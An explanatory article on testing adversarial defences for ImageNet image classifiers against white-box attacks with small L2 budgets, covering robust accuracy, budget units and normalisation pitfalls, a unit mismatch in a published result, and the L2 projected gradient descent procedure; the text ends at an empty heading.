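# Evaluating adversarial defences on ImageNet against white-box attacks with small L2 budgets

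## What a white-box robustness test measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial defence is a method for keeping the classifier correct despite such changes, and a robustness test is an attempt to measure how well it works. In a white-box test, the tester acts as an attacker who knows the whole defended model.

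Researchers run many of these tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They nearly always use the portion prepared for a yearly competition, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, with one correct label per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that people usually evaluate models on the validation set because the organisers do not release the test labels. The usual score in robustness work is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct label. The competition mainly used top-5 error, a more lenient measure that *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose correct label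 is not among the model's five best guesses. Models typically receive each photograph at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these altered pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x, with pixel values from 0 to 1, picked a wrong label, and searched for the shortest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r. They altered a set of photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had classified correctly, so that it labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

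The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In a test on handwritten digits, the same researchers added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini and Wagner later fooled Inception v3, a newer ImageNet network, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016).

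The test must limit the change to the image, because an attacker with no limit could replace a cat with a dog. The limit, called the budget and written ε, is the maximum length of the change δ. The L2 norm measures Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Changing one greyscale pixel from black (0) to white (1) has length 1 under both norms. Changing 10,000 values by 0.01 each also has an L2 length of 1, but an L∞ length of only 0.01. An L2 budget therefore allows either a large change in a few places or a small change across the whole image.

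Neither norm matches human vision very well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-limited attacks represent real threats poorly. They still defend using these attacks because the definition is exact and a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. A model that passes may still fail under those conditions.

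An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must return one particular wrong label. The untargeted attack is easier in principle, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. But search methods are imperfect, and aiming at one wrong class after another sometimes works better than pushing the model away from the right answer, so a tester may well use targeted searches even when any wrong label would count. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the standard attack suite AutoAttack, found that aiming at the nine most likely wrong classes gave the stronger result in 35 of 36 comparisons for one attack and 29 of 32 for another.

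### The worst case, image by image

The main result of a test is robust accuracy. A model earns credit for an image only if it answers correctly under every change within the budget. Over N images $x_i$ with right labels $y_i$, for a classifier f:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\}$$

The term after the minimum is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $x_i+\delta$ must be a valid image. The minimum is inside the average because the attacker picks a new change for each image. The budget allows making no change, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, in which robust accuracy at ε is the share of images for which the smallest change that causes an error is longer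 than ε.

Random trials are no substitute for measuring worst-case performance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches for one does not rely on chance.

For a large network, however, computing the minimum exactly is usually intractable. Testers instead run an attack, typically a search that follows the model's gradients, the derivatives that show which pixel changes raise the error. If the search finds a change within the budget that makes the model misclassify the image, the model is definitely not robust on that image. If the search finds nothing, the tester has to count the image as robust, even though a better search might have succeeded. The measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, while a mathematical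 proof of robustness gives a lower bound. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry between an attacker, who needs one method that works, and a defender, who has to show that none does.

The bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then used three stronger attacks to find adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks for small-image datasets. Only the attacks had changed between the two tests. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain that this can happen without bad faith, because an attack only approximates the true worst case and a model can become good at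 resisting that approximation alone. Using search methods that need no gradients, they reduced the accuracy of several published defences under attack to near zero.

The gap is often much smaller for models trained on adversarial examples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four such ImageNet models, all tested on the same 1,000 validation images with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a basic gradient attack, run here for 100 steps. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds.

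| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The 4.3-point difference for ResNet-101 means that AutoAttack broke at least 43 images that had survived PGD. The lower figure is the better estimate, but it is still an upper bound, and the table does not show how far it is above the true robust accuracy. Using a sample of 1,000 images also adds a sampling error of about 1.5 points, which a stronger attack would not reduce.

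The formula also determines how to combine attacks. An image counts as broken if any change within the budget works on it, whichever attack finds that change. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another breaks images 4 to 7. Each alone leaves 60% of the images unbroken, but together they leave 30%, which is the figure to report. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image like this rather than reporting only the single best attack.

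### What the attacker knows

Athalye and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full workings of the defence. The attacker lacks only the random values that a randomised defence draws at test time, but knows their distribution.

White-box testing follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues count something as a legitimate secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second because an attacker can find it by subtraction. A black-box attacker knows less, perhaps only the model's answers, so robustness against white-box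 attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse.

A still weaker attacker does not know that a defence exists. Carlini and Wagner (2017) included this "zero-knowledge" attacker when they examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that an unaware attacker made from handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm against the defended network itself, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger in L2 norm.

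Some designers nevertheless judged their defences by attackers unaware of them. One defence at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, put a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. Its designers claimed white-box security against attackers who ignored the denoiser, and cited Carlini and Wagner's work for calling such attacks "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, replied that such security "is not useful". They argued that Carlini and Wagner had defined this weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and that many older schemes already met the standard. Any serious attacker would try to get round a possible defence, since even a black-box attacker knows that one might be in place. Athalye and Carlini then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together.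 Accuracy fell to 0% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, a tighter limit than the designers had used.

Robust accuracy is a property of the model, and for a model without randomness, R(ε) does not depend on what the attacker knows. This holds even if a company's real attackers are uninformed, which may be true for a while. Knowledge matters because it helps the search get closer to the minimum, so a test with an uninformed attacker gives only a very loose upper bound on R(ε). Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about motives, noting that a researcher who has no interest in security and only wants to know how a model behaves at its worst needs the informed attacker just as much.

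### The main kinds of defence

*Contract And Conquer* (2026) divides defences into empirical ones, supported by test results, and certified ones, supported by a proof. Most empirical defences on ImageNet belong to four families.

- Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, that an attack generates along the way.
- Input transformation alters every image before classification, for instance by swapping some pixels for their neighbours and smoothing the result.
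- Purification, as *NADD* (2026) describes it, uses a generative model, in recent work often a diffusion model, to restore a clean image before the classifier sees it.
- Internal randomness means drawing random values inside the network, so that the same image produces slightly different computations each time.

Certified methods prove, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the answer. Results for the other four depend entirely on the quality of the attack, and *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences never tested against strong, tailored attacks have often been less robust than claimed.

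### Why ImageNet needs its own treatment

Much of the research on defences uses CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. An ImageNet input at the usual size has 49 times as many values, so the same L2 budget, spread evenly, allows only a seventh of the change per value. Conclusions from small datasets also often don't hold on other datasets. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that detectors that did well against unaware attackers on handwritten digits had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

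ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds, many of which the organisers added in 2012 to test fine distinctions. An untargeted attack fully succeeds if it makes a classifier label a German shepherd as a Doberman, but Athalye and colleagues doubted that such an error means much. In their own ImageNet experiments, they used randomly chosen target classes, which makes the attacker's task harder. They added that defenders should argue that their defences are robust to untargeted attacks, which are harder to withstand.

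Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured how common these near misses are, using 289,244 adversarial examples that were made on one network and also fooled another. In 71% of cases, the new label was already among the top five predictions for the original photograph, and 84.6% of the examples made from images of canines were classified as another canine. These percentages may not hold for small-budget white-box attacks, because the examples were transferred between models and some had an L∞ budget as large as 38/255. They still show why an untargeted robust accuracy of 60% does not mean that an attacker can turn the other 40% of images into any class. A high success rate for targeted attacks with random targets is much stronger evidence that a defence has collapsed than a low untargeted robust accuracy.

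The remaining difference is the amount of computation needed for training and testing. Generating adversarial examples during training takes a lot of computation at this scale, which helps explain why there are fewer models to compare. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) collects 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. For testing, Scionis and colleagues put AutoAttack's computation at up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per image, so the full validation set could require about 378 million passes through a large network.

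To save computation, testers use 1,000 images instead of 50,000, or target nine wrong classes out of 999. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, on the grounds that attacks usually succeed early on vulnerable images. That may well be true for most images. But while using fewer images adds noise that can make the estimate too high or too low, skipping target classes, attacks or steps can only leave adversarial examples unfound, which makes a defence look better than it is.

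## Choosing the L2 budget and converting its units

Robust accuracy means little without the L2 budget used in the attack, and the same numerical budget can represent very different limits. A budget of 0.5 is fairly demanding on CIFAR-10's small images but mild on ImageNet photographs. Researchers also report L2 changes in three different units, on several pixel scales, and at different points between the image file and the network. The tester has to settle the budget, unit, scale and measurement point before running an attack, because even a perfect attack gives a misleading result at the wrong budget.

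### What a testable claim contains

Athalye and colleagues ask designers of defences to make specific, testable claims, and they give two examples. One is 90% accuracy on adversarial examples with an L∞ distortion of at most 0.031. The other is that fooling the defended model takes, on average, twice the L2 distortion needed to fool a baseline model, which the designer must also define.

The first kind of claim is easier to check, because anyone can refute it by finding enough new adversarial examples within the limit. An average distance depends on which images the attack broke. Suppose an attack fools a model on ten images, nine of them with a change of length 1 and the last with a change of length 6, for a mean of 1.5. A weaker attack that fails on the last image has a mean of 1.0 over its successes, so it looks better.

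A full claim for a small-budget L2 test could be worded like this:

> The model with the published weights correctly classifies at least 40% of a listed set of 5,000 ImageNet validation images under every perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 or less. The images are 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the norm is measured on these values before any step of the defence. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training procedure and the defence, but not the random values that the defence draws for each image.

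The list of images lets a second team attack the same ones. The percentage also needs a clear denominator. If a model is right on 70 of 100 images before the attack and on 35 afterwards, its robust accuracy is 35%, but it has kept 50% of the images it originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues quote a figure of the second kind, 32.8%, from the designers of a randomised ImageNet defence. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) instead counts an attack as successful whenever the prediction changes, even if the original prediction was wrong.

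A randomised model may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a robustness claim about it also needs a rule for when an attack counts as successful. In their strictest tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

They found that researchers used terms such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for slightly different things. They suggest listing what the attacker knows instead: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, and either the exact random values or only their distribution. If the attacker lacks the weights, the list should include whether the attacker can query the model and whether queries return a label, probabilities or raw scores. For a claim to be convincing, they think the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm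 and have query access.

They reject limits on the attacker's computing power. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, the first model isn't more robust. Any real test stops after a finite number of steps, but that limits the evidence for a robustness claim and shouldn't become part of the claim.

### Three ways to state the size of a change

Let an image x have n values and let δ be the change to it. The three measures in common use are the raw L2 length, the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value, and the length relative to the image's own length:

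$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j^2}\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\delta)=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}\qquad r(\delta,x)=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 pixel values. If these range from 0 to 1, the greatest possible L2 distance between two images is √n ≈ 388, the distance from all black to all white. A budget of ε = 3 is less than 1% of that.

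Dividing by 388 converts a raw length into an RMS change. For ε = 3, this is 0.0077, or about 2/255, which is two brightness steps in an 8-bit image. For ε = 0.5, it is about 0.33/255, a third of a step. These are averages, so an attacker with ε = 3 could instead change nine values from 0 to 1 and leave the other 150,519 unchanged.

The same factor links L2 to L∞. In L2 terms, the largest change that an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows is one that shifts every value by 4/255, and its length is 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. Although this is more than 3, the set of changes allowed by the L∞ budget doesn't contain the set allowed by an L2 budget of ε = 3, or the reverse. The L2 attacker can't change every value by the full 4/255, but can change a few hundred values by ten times that much.

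Comparisons between datasets need the conversion too. For L2 tests, Scionis and colleagues use reference budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so a budget of 0.5 allows an RMS change of 2.3/255 per value, slightly more than 3.0 allows on a 224 × 224 image.

A fixed relative budget allows larger raw changes to bright images than to dark ones, because relative length depends on the picture as well as the change. The usual ImageNet normalisation constants are channel means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, which imply an RMS pixel value of about 0.5 for a typical photograph. At that value, a relative length of 0.01 is an RMS change of about 0.005 and a raw length of about 1.9. The same relative length allows a raw length of 0.8 for a dark photograph with an RMS value of 0.2, and 3.1 for a bright one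 with an RMS value of 0.8.

Guo and colleagues add a further complication by averaging the relative length over all N images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_i-x_i'\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}$$

Here $x_i'$ is the altered version of image $x_i$. Relative changes of 0.002 and 0.018 average 0.01, though one is nine times the other. In several experiments, they tuned each attack to reach an average of about 0.06. That average describes the attack's overall strength, but some images exceeded it, and it can't be converted exactly into an ε. The typical raw L2 length at that level would be about 12, four times the largest standard ImageNet budget mentioned here.

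### Where to measure the change

The pixel scale is the simplest source of error. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 on the 0–1 scale has a norm of 765 if pixels run from 0 to 255, and 6 if they run from −1 to 1. An error of a factor of two is easy to miss, while a factor of 255 is usually obvious because the attack either fails completely or produces images that look like static.

Channel normalisation causes a subtler error. Before an ImageNet network processes a photograph, standard code subtracts the channel means and divides by the standard deviations. The subtraction cancels out when the tester compares the altered image with the original, but the division makes every change about 4.4 times as long. A tester who imposes ε = 3 after this step therefore allows a length of only about 0.68 in pixel values, and will report a robust accuracy that is much too high. A change of length 3 in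 pixel values has a length of about 13 after normalisation.

Normalisation also increases relative lengths, but only about 2.2-fold, because the change to the image grows 4.4-fold while the RMS value of a typical photograph roughly doubles, from 0.5 to about 1. A relative length of 0.01 becomes roughly 0.022. The example attack script that Guo and colleagues released has normalisation switched on, which is ordinary practice because the network expects normalised input. Anyone who adapts such a script has to check which version of the image the distance calculation uses.

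Resizing matters because raw L2 length grows with the number of values. When an image is enlarged from 224 × 224 to 299 × 299, the input size for Inception v3, a smooth pattern of brightness changes keeps roughly the same RMS value, but its raw length rises by about a third. The budget would have to rise from 3 to about 4 to allow the same RMS change. Leaving it at 3 reduces the allowed RMS change from about 2/255 to 1.5/255.

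L∞ budgets work differently, since the attacker can change every additional value by the full budget. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, point out that higher resolution makes an attack with a fixed L∞ budget stronger, and were surprised that their models still scored better at higher resolution. With a fixed L2 budget, higher resolution lets the attacker use finer patterns but reduces the average change available per value, so a better score would be harder to interpret.

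A defence can also change the effective budget by resizing the image internally. Suppose a model takes 448 × 448 images and starts by replacing each 2 × 2 block with its average. This step shrinks an input change of L2 length 3 to at most 1.5. The attacker reaches 1.5 by changing all four values in each block equally, and any other pattern shrinks more. At "ε = 3", the model may look more robust than one that takes 224 × 224 images only because its attacker had half the effective budget.

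Enlarging an image has the opposite effect. One of the defences that Guo and colleagues tested cuts 90 × 90 crops from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each crop to 224 × 224 and averages the predictions. Enlarging a crop makes the L2 norm of a smooth change within it about 2.5 times as large, so a tester who measured the change at that stage would greatly overestimate the budget the attacker had used. It is safest to measure the change in pixel values on the image the attacker submits, and to state that image's resolution. To compare two models with different input sizes, the tester can report the RMS change alongside ε, or start from the same 224 × 224 images and treat any enlargement as part of the model.

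### A tenfold mismatch in a well-known result

Unit errors also occur in careful work, and this affects how to read one of the best-known L2 results on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues attacked the input transformations of Guo and colleagues and reduced accuracy with the strongest one to 0%. In the July 2018 version of their paper, the summary table lists the L2 distortion as 0.005, but the text describes an RMS change of 0.05 and equates it with a relative length of 0.01 under Guo and colleagues' definition.

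These figures cannot all be right. The following check is a reconstruction from the published numbers, not something that Athalye and colleagues state. Relative length is the RMS change divided by the image's RMS value, so an RMS change of 0.05 and a relative length of 0.01 require

$$\mathrm{RMS}(x)=\frac{0.05}{0.01}=5$$

With pixels between 0 and 1, an image's RMS value cannot exceed 1. The 0.005 in the table requires an RMS value of 0.5, almost exactly that of a typical photograph. Another version of the paper, which covers eight defences, has 0.007 instead, which would require an RMS value of 0.7. A bright picture could have that value.

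The 0.05 doesn't work under other conventions either. After normalisation with the usual constants, the largest possible pixel value is about 2.6, still well below 5. Counting each pixel once, rather than its three colour values separately, raises the maximum to only 1.7.

The context also suggests that the figure of 0.05 is an error. Athalye and colleagues describe their budget as the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered. But on a typical photograph, an RMS change of 0.05 is a relative length of about 0.1, and Guo and colleagues describe attacks with relative lengths approaching 0.08 as strong. The text most likely has a misplaced decimal point.

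The difference affects how strong the result is. At 224 × 224, an RMS change of 0.005 has a raw length of 1.9, while 0.05 has one of 19. If the smaller figure is right, the defence collapsed at a budget considered small in current tests, whereas the larger figure would make the collapse weak evidence about small changes. The arithmetic shows which published figures are compatible, but not which limit the attack code enforced, so anyone who needs the exact budget should rerun the attack with a stated ε.

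The same table also lists 0.005 for a defence tested on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 handwritten digits, but this may not be the same budget. In an appendix, Athalye and colleagues convert an MNIST length of 1.45 into a "per-pixel normalized" 0.0019 by dividing it by 784, the number of pixels. Dividing by 28, the square root of 784, would give the true RMS change of 0.052.

On this scale, the MNIST entry of 0.005 is a raw length of about 4 and an RMS change of about 0.14. The ImageNet entry can't use the same scale, because 0.005 × 150,528 is 753, almost twice the distance from a black image to a white one. The two identical entries therefore almost certainly use different units, and the MNIST attacker was allowed nearly 30 times as much change per value on average.

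### Changes smaller than one brightness step

The precision of image files also limits small L2 budgets in practice. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can hold is 1/255 of the range. An attack normally works with continuous values, and saving its result rounds each value to the nearest step. Guo and colleagues used much coarser rounding, to only 3 bits per value, as a defence because it can remove small adversarial changes.

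If the original pixel values lie exactly on 8-bit levels, saving the image at 8 bits per channel erases any change smaller than half a level. In a 224 × 224 RGB image with values in [0, 1], a perturbation spread evenly across all values is that small when its L2 norm is below 0.76, so rounding completely removes an even perturbation at ε = 0.5.

Adversarial changes are rarely so even. Suppose they follow a bell curve and have a total L2 length of 0.5. About 13% of the values then move by more than half a step, and rounding turns each of these moves into a full step. The saved change has a length of about 0.54, which exceeds the budget, and its shape differs from the one the attack found, so it may no longer fool the model. At a total length of 0.2, only about 20 of the 150,528 changes would survive rounding, and the attack would almost certainly fail.

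An attacker who knows about the rounding can search among whole-step changes from the start, so rounding does not make a model safe at small budgets. At ε = 0.5, the budget allows one-step changes to 16,256 values, almost 11% of a 224 × 224 image, and the attacker can choose which values to change and whether to raise or lower each one. Carlini and Wagner's attack on Inception v3 altered only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, so no value changed by more than one step. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by one step gives a raw length of only 1.5.

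The tester should therefore say whether the attacker supplies continuous values or an 8-bit file. Continuous values suit a claim about the network itself. They give the attacker more options, so true robust accuracy can be no higher than with 8-bit files. For a claim about a system that receives image files, the tester should round each adversarial example, measure the length of the change again and check that the model still gets the image wrong. At ε = 3, rounding usually has little effect on the length, adding only about 1% for an evenly varied change, but below about ε = 0.8 rounding can determine the result.

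### Which budgets separate one model from another

The table converts some published budgets to a common scale. We assume 224 × 224 images with an RMS value of 0.5, so all the relative lengths are approximate, as is the raw length for Guo and colleagues.

| Budget | Raw L2 length | RMS change | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.003 |
| Athalye and colleagues, RMS 0.005 from their table | 1.9 | 1.3/255 | 0.010 |
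| Singh and colleagues, ε = 2 | 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.010 |
| Scionis and colleagues, ε = 3 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 0.015 |
| Corner of the L∞ budget 4/255 | 6.1 | 4.0/255 | 0.031 |
| Guo and colleagues, average relative length 0.06 | 12 | 7.7/255 | 0.060 |

Expressed in the same units, the L2 budget for the attack on the input transformations is nearly the same as the one Singh and colleagues used in their tests five years later.

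A useful budget is large enough to defeat an undefended model and small enough to leave the better defended ones with some accuracy. Undefended networks fail at budgets well within the table's range. Even for a targeted attack, which made AlexNet label every photograph an ostrich, Szegedy and colleagues used an average RMS distortion of 0.0065, or a raw L2 length of about 2.5 at 224 × 224. Guo and colleagues report that their attacks fooled an undefended ResNet-50 in nearly all cases, and that even the simplest, which takes a single gradient step, succeeded 80–90% of the time.

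Results for defended models suggest that ε = 3 is well past the point where an undefended network fails. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet models at this budget, all trained on adversarial examples with an L∞ limit. Under their strongest set of attacks, the best model kept 31.3% accuracy and the worst 1.0%. An undefended network would be expected to score about zero.

So ε = 3 separates the strongest of these models from an undefended one very clearly, but separates the weakest much less clearly. Four of the ten scored between 1.0% and 3.4%, which is 10 to 34 of the 1,000 test images. With so few images classified correctly, chance results on a handful of them could change the order of these four models. A smaller budget would leave more images correctly classified and distinguish the four more reliably.

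At ε = 2, Singh and colleagues found large differences that did not appear in their L∞ test. They trained two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, in the same way. One had the usual first layer, which cuts the image into separate 4 × 4 patches, and the other replaced it with two ordinary convolutional layers. The two scored 37.1% and 37.6% against an L∞ budget of 4/255, but 28.9% and 40.2% against an L2 budget of 2. The test used 5,000 images, so the sampling error for each figure is under one point, too small to explain an 11-point gap.

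Budgets well below 0.5 have the opposite weakness, because every model's robust accuracy approaches its clean accuracy as ε approaches zero, leaving less room for a defence to show a benefit. The budget at which this becomes a problem depends on the undefended model, so the tester should attack one as a control, with the same images, attack and budgets. If the control still classifies most images correctly, a high score for the defended model is weak evidence for the defence. A high score could also mean that the attack is too weak, but a sharp fall in the control's accuracy helps to rule that out.

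One way to choose the budgets is to base them on how large a change an attack needs to fool each model. To trace AutoAttack's results over a range of budgets, Scionis and colleagues first ran other attacks to find the size of the smallest successful change to each image. They then tested each model at nine percentiles of those distances, plus the reference budget of 3.0. This places the test budgets where the model's accuracy is falling. To compare several models, though, the tester needs to combine the budgets into one list and fix it before seeing the final results. Model rankings change with the budget, so someone could otherwise pick a budget at which a favoured model leads.

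### The case against norm limits

Real attackers don't work within an L2 budget. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a filter can crop it, tilt it, add a border or cover part of it. Most of these edits have an L2 norm far above 3, yet people can still see what the picture shows. A test that excludes such edits can seem irrelevant to security.

Athalye and colleagues accept much of this. Their talk slides give two definitions of an adversarial example. The first is any input crafted to fool a network, which they call correct but hard to formalise. The second is a misclassified input within a distance ε of a given image, which they call "Not complete" but easy to formalise.

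Part of the case for the second definition is that norm limits are exact, a property that Carlini and colleagues value. A limit such as "changes that a person wouldn't notice" is closer to the real concern, but two teams could disagree about whether an image breaks it. If they use the same units, they can quickly settle whether a change has an L2 length of more than 2.

Robustness within a small L2 budget is also a minimal requirement for a defence. If a model fails when pixel values change by 1/255 or 2/255 on average, its designer can't object that the attack was unreasonable, because the altered photograph looks the same as the original. This argument is strong at ε = 2 or 3 but weaker at ε = 0.2, where a successful change may be lost when the image is saved to a file. A failure at ε = 0.2 still shows how close the model's decision boundary is to ordinary images, but an attacker may not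 be able to send the altered image.

The objection is stronger against models that pass. Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on L∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness to other kinds of change, and later ImageNet results support this. One of the ten models that Scionis and colleagues tested kept 45.3% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 but only 4.8% at an L2 budget of 3. Both budgets allow only small changes by ordinary standards. If robustness carries over so poorly from one to the other, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to crops, borders and stickers. A designer whose model passes an L2 test at ε = 3 has good grounds to claim robustness to L2 changes up to 3, but would need a separate test for anything else.

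## Running an attack inside the L2 budget

The tester has to find a change within the budget that makes the model misclassify the image. For a linear classifier, a few lines of arithmetic give the best possible change. For a large network, that arithmetic holds only approximately and only near the current image, so attacks repeat much the same steps many times.

### An attack worked out by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs that computes the score

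$$s(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2.5$$

and answers correctly whenever the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1. The gradient of the score is (3, 4) everywhere and has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving a distance t straight against it lowers the score by 5t. The score reaches zero at t = 1/5 = 0.2, at the point (0.38, 0.34). Every other direction lowers the score more slowly, so 0.2 is the distance to the nearest error.

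A budget of ε = 0.15 is therefore too small. The attacker can lower the score only to 0.25, so the classifier is robust at this input for this budget. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score to −0.25 and succeeds.

An attack with enough budget still fails if it changes the input in the wrong direction. Lowering only the first input by 0.25 leaves the score at 0.25, and only about a fifth of all changes of that length succeed. A random change is far less likely to succeed on a photograph with 150,528 values, because typically only about 1/388 of its length lies along the gradient. Random noise therefore has to be much larger than an adversarial change to do the same damage.

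A network with many classes has one raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class i, and picks the class with the highest. The distance to the boundary between the right class y and a wrong class l is then roughly the gap between their logits divided by how fast that gap can close:

$$d_l\approx\frac{z_y-z_l}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_l\|_2}$$

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, base an attack on this formula. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, but in a deep network the gradients change as the image changes, so the attacker takes a step, recomputes them and continues from the new image.

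### L2 projected gradient descent

PGD looks for the change of length at most ε that makes the model's loss as high as possible. The loss is a number that grows as the model does worse on the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for PGD as the standard gradient attack. They worked with L∞ budgets and moved every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The L2 version keeps the gradient's direction and scales it to unit length:

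1. Start from a random change δ of length at most ε, or from no change at all.
2. Run the model forwards on x + δ to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Divide g by its own length and move a distance η, the step size, along it.
4. If the change is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without altering its direction. This is the projection.
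5. Clip the pixel values of the altered image to the range 0–1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the model gets the image wrong or the steps run out.

In symbols, one round is

$$\delta'=\delta_k+\eta\,\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_2},\qquad \delta''=\delta'\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta'\|_2}\right),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x+\delta'')-x$$

On the linear classifier, with ε = 0.25, η = 0.1 and no random start, the first two steps lower the score from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0. The third step makes the change 0.3 long, so the projection shortens it to 0.25, and the score ends at −0.25. With ε = 0.15, the second step already exceeds the limit. The projection shortens the change to 0.15, which gives a score of 0.25, and every later step returns to the same point.

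Scaling the gradient to unit length makes η a distance in the same unit as ε. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the usual loss starts very low on an image the model classifies confidently and can rise by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single multiplier of the raw gradient suits the whole run.

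Clipping pixel values to [0, 1] can't push the perturbation over the L2 budget, because it only moves values back towards the original image, but it can leave part of the budget unused. In an overexposed sky, where the values are already at 1, clipping removes every attempted increase, and the perturbation's L2 norm ends up below ε. Later steps can use the remainder elsewhere in the image.

Step 2 works only if the defended model has a useful gradient. Some defences block the gradient, and the attacker then needs a differentiable stand-in for the part that blocks it (BPDA). Others randomise the gradient, and the attacker then needs to average it over many random draws (EOT).

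### Step size, iterations and restarts

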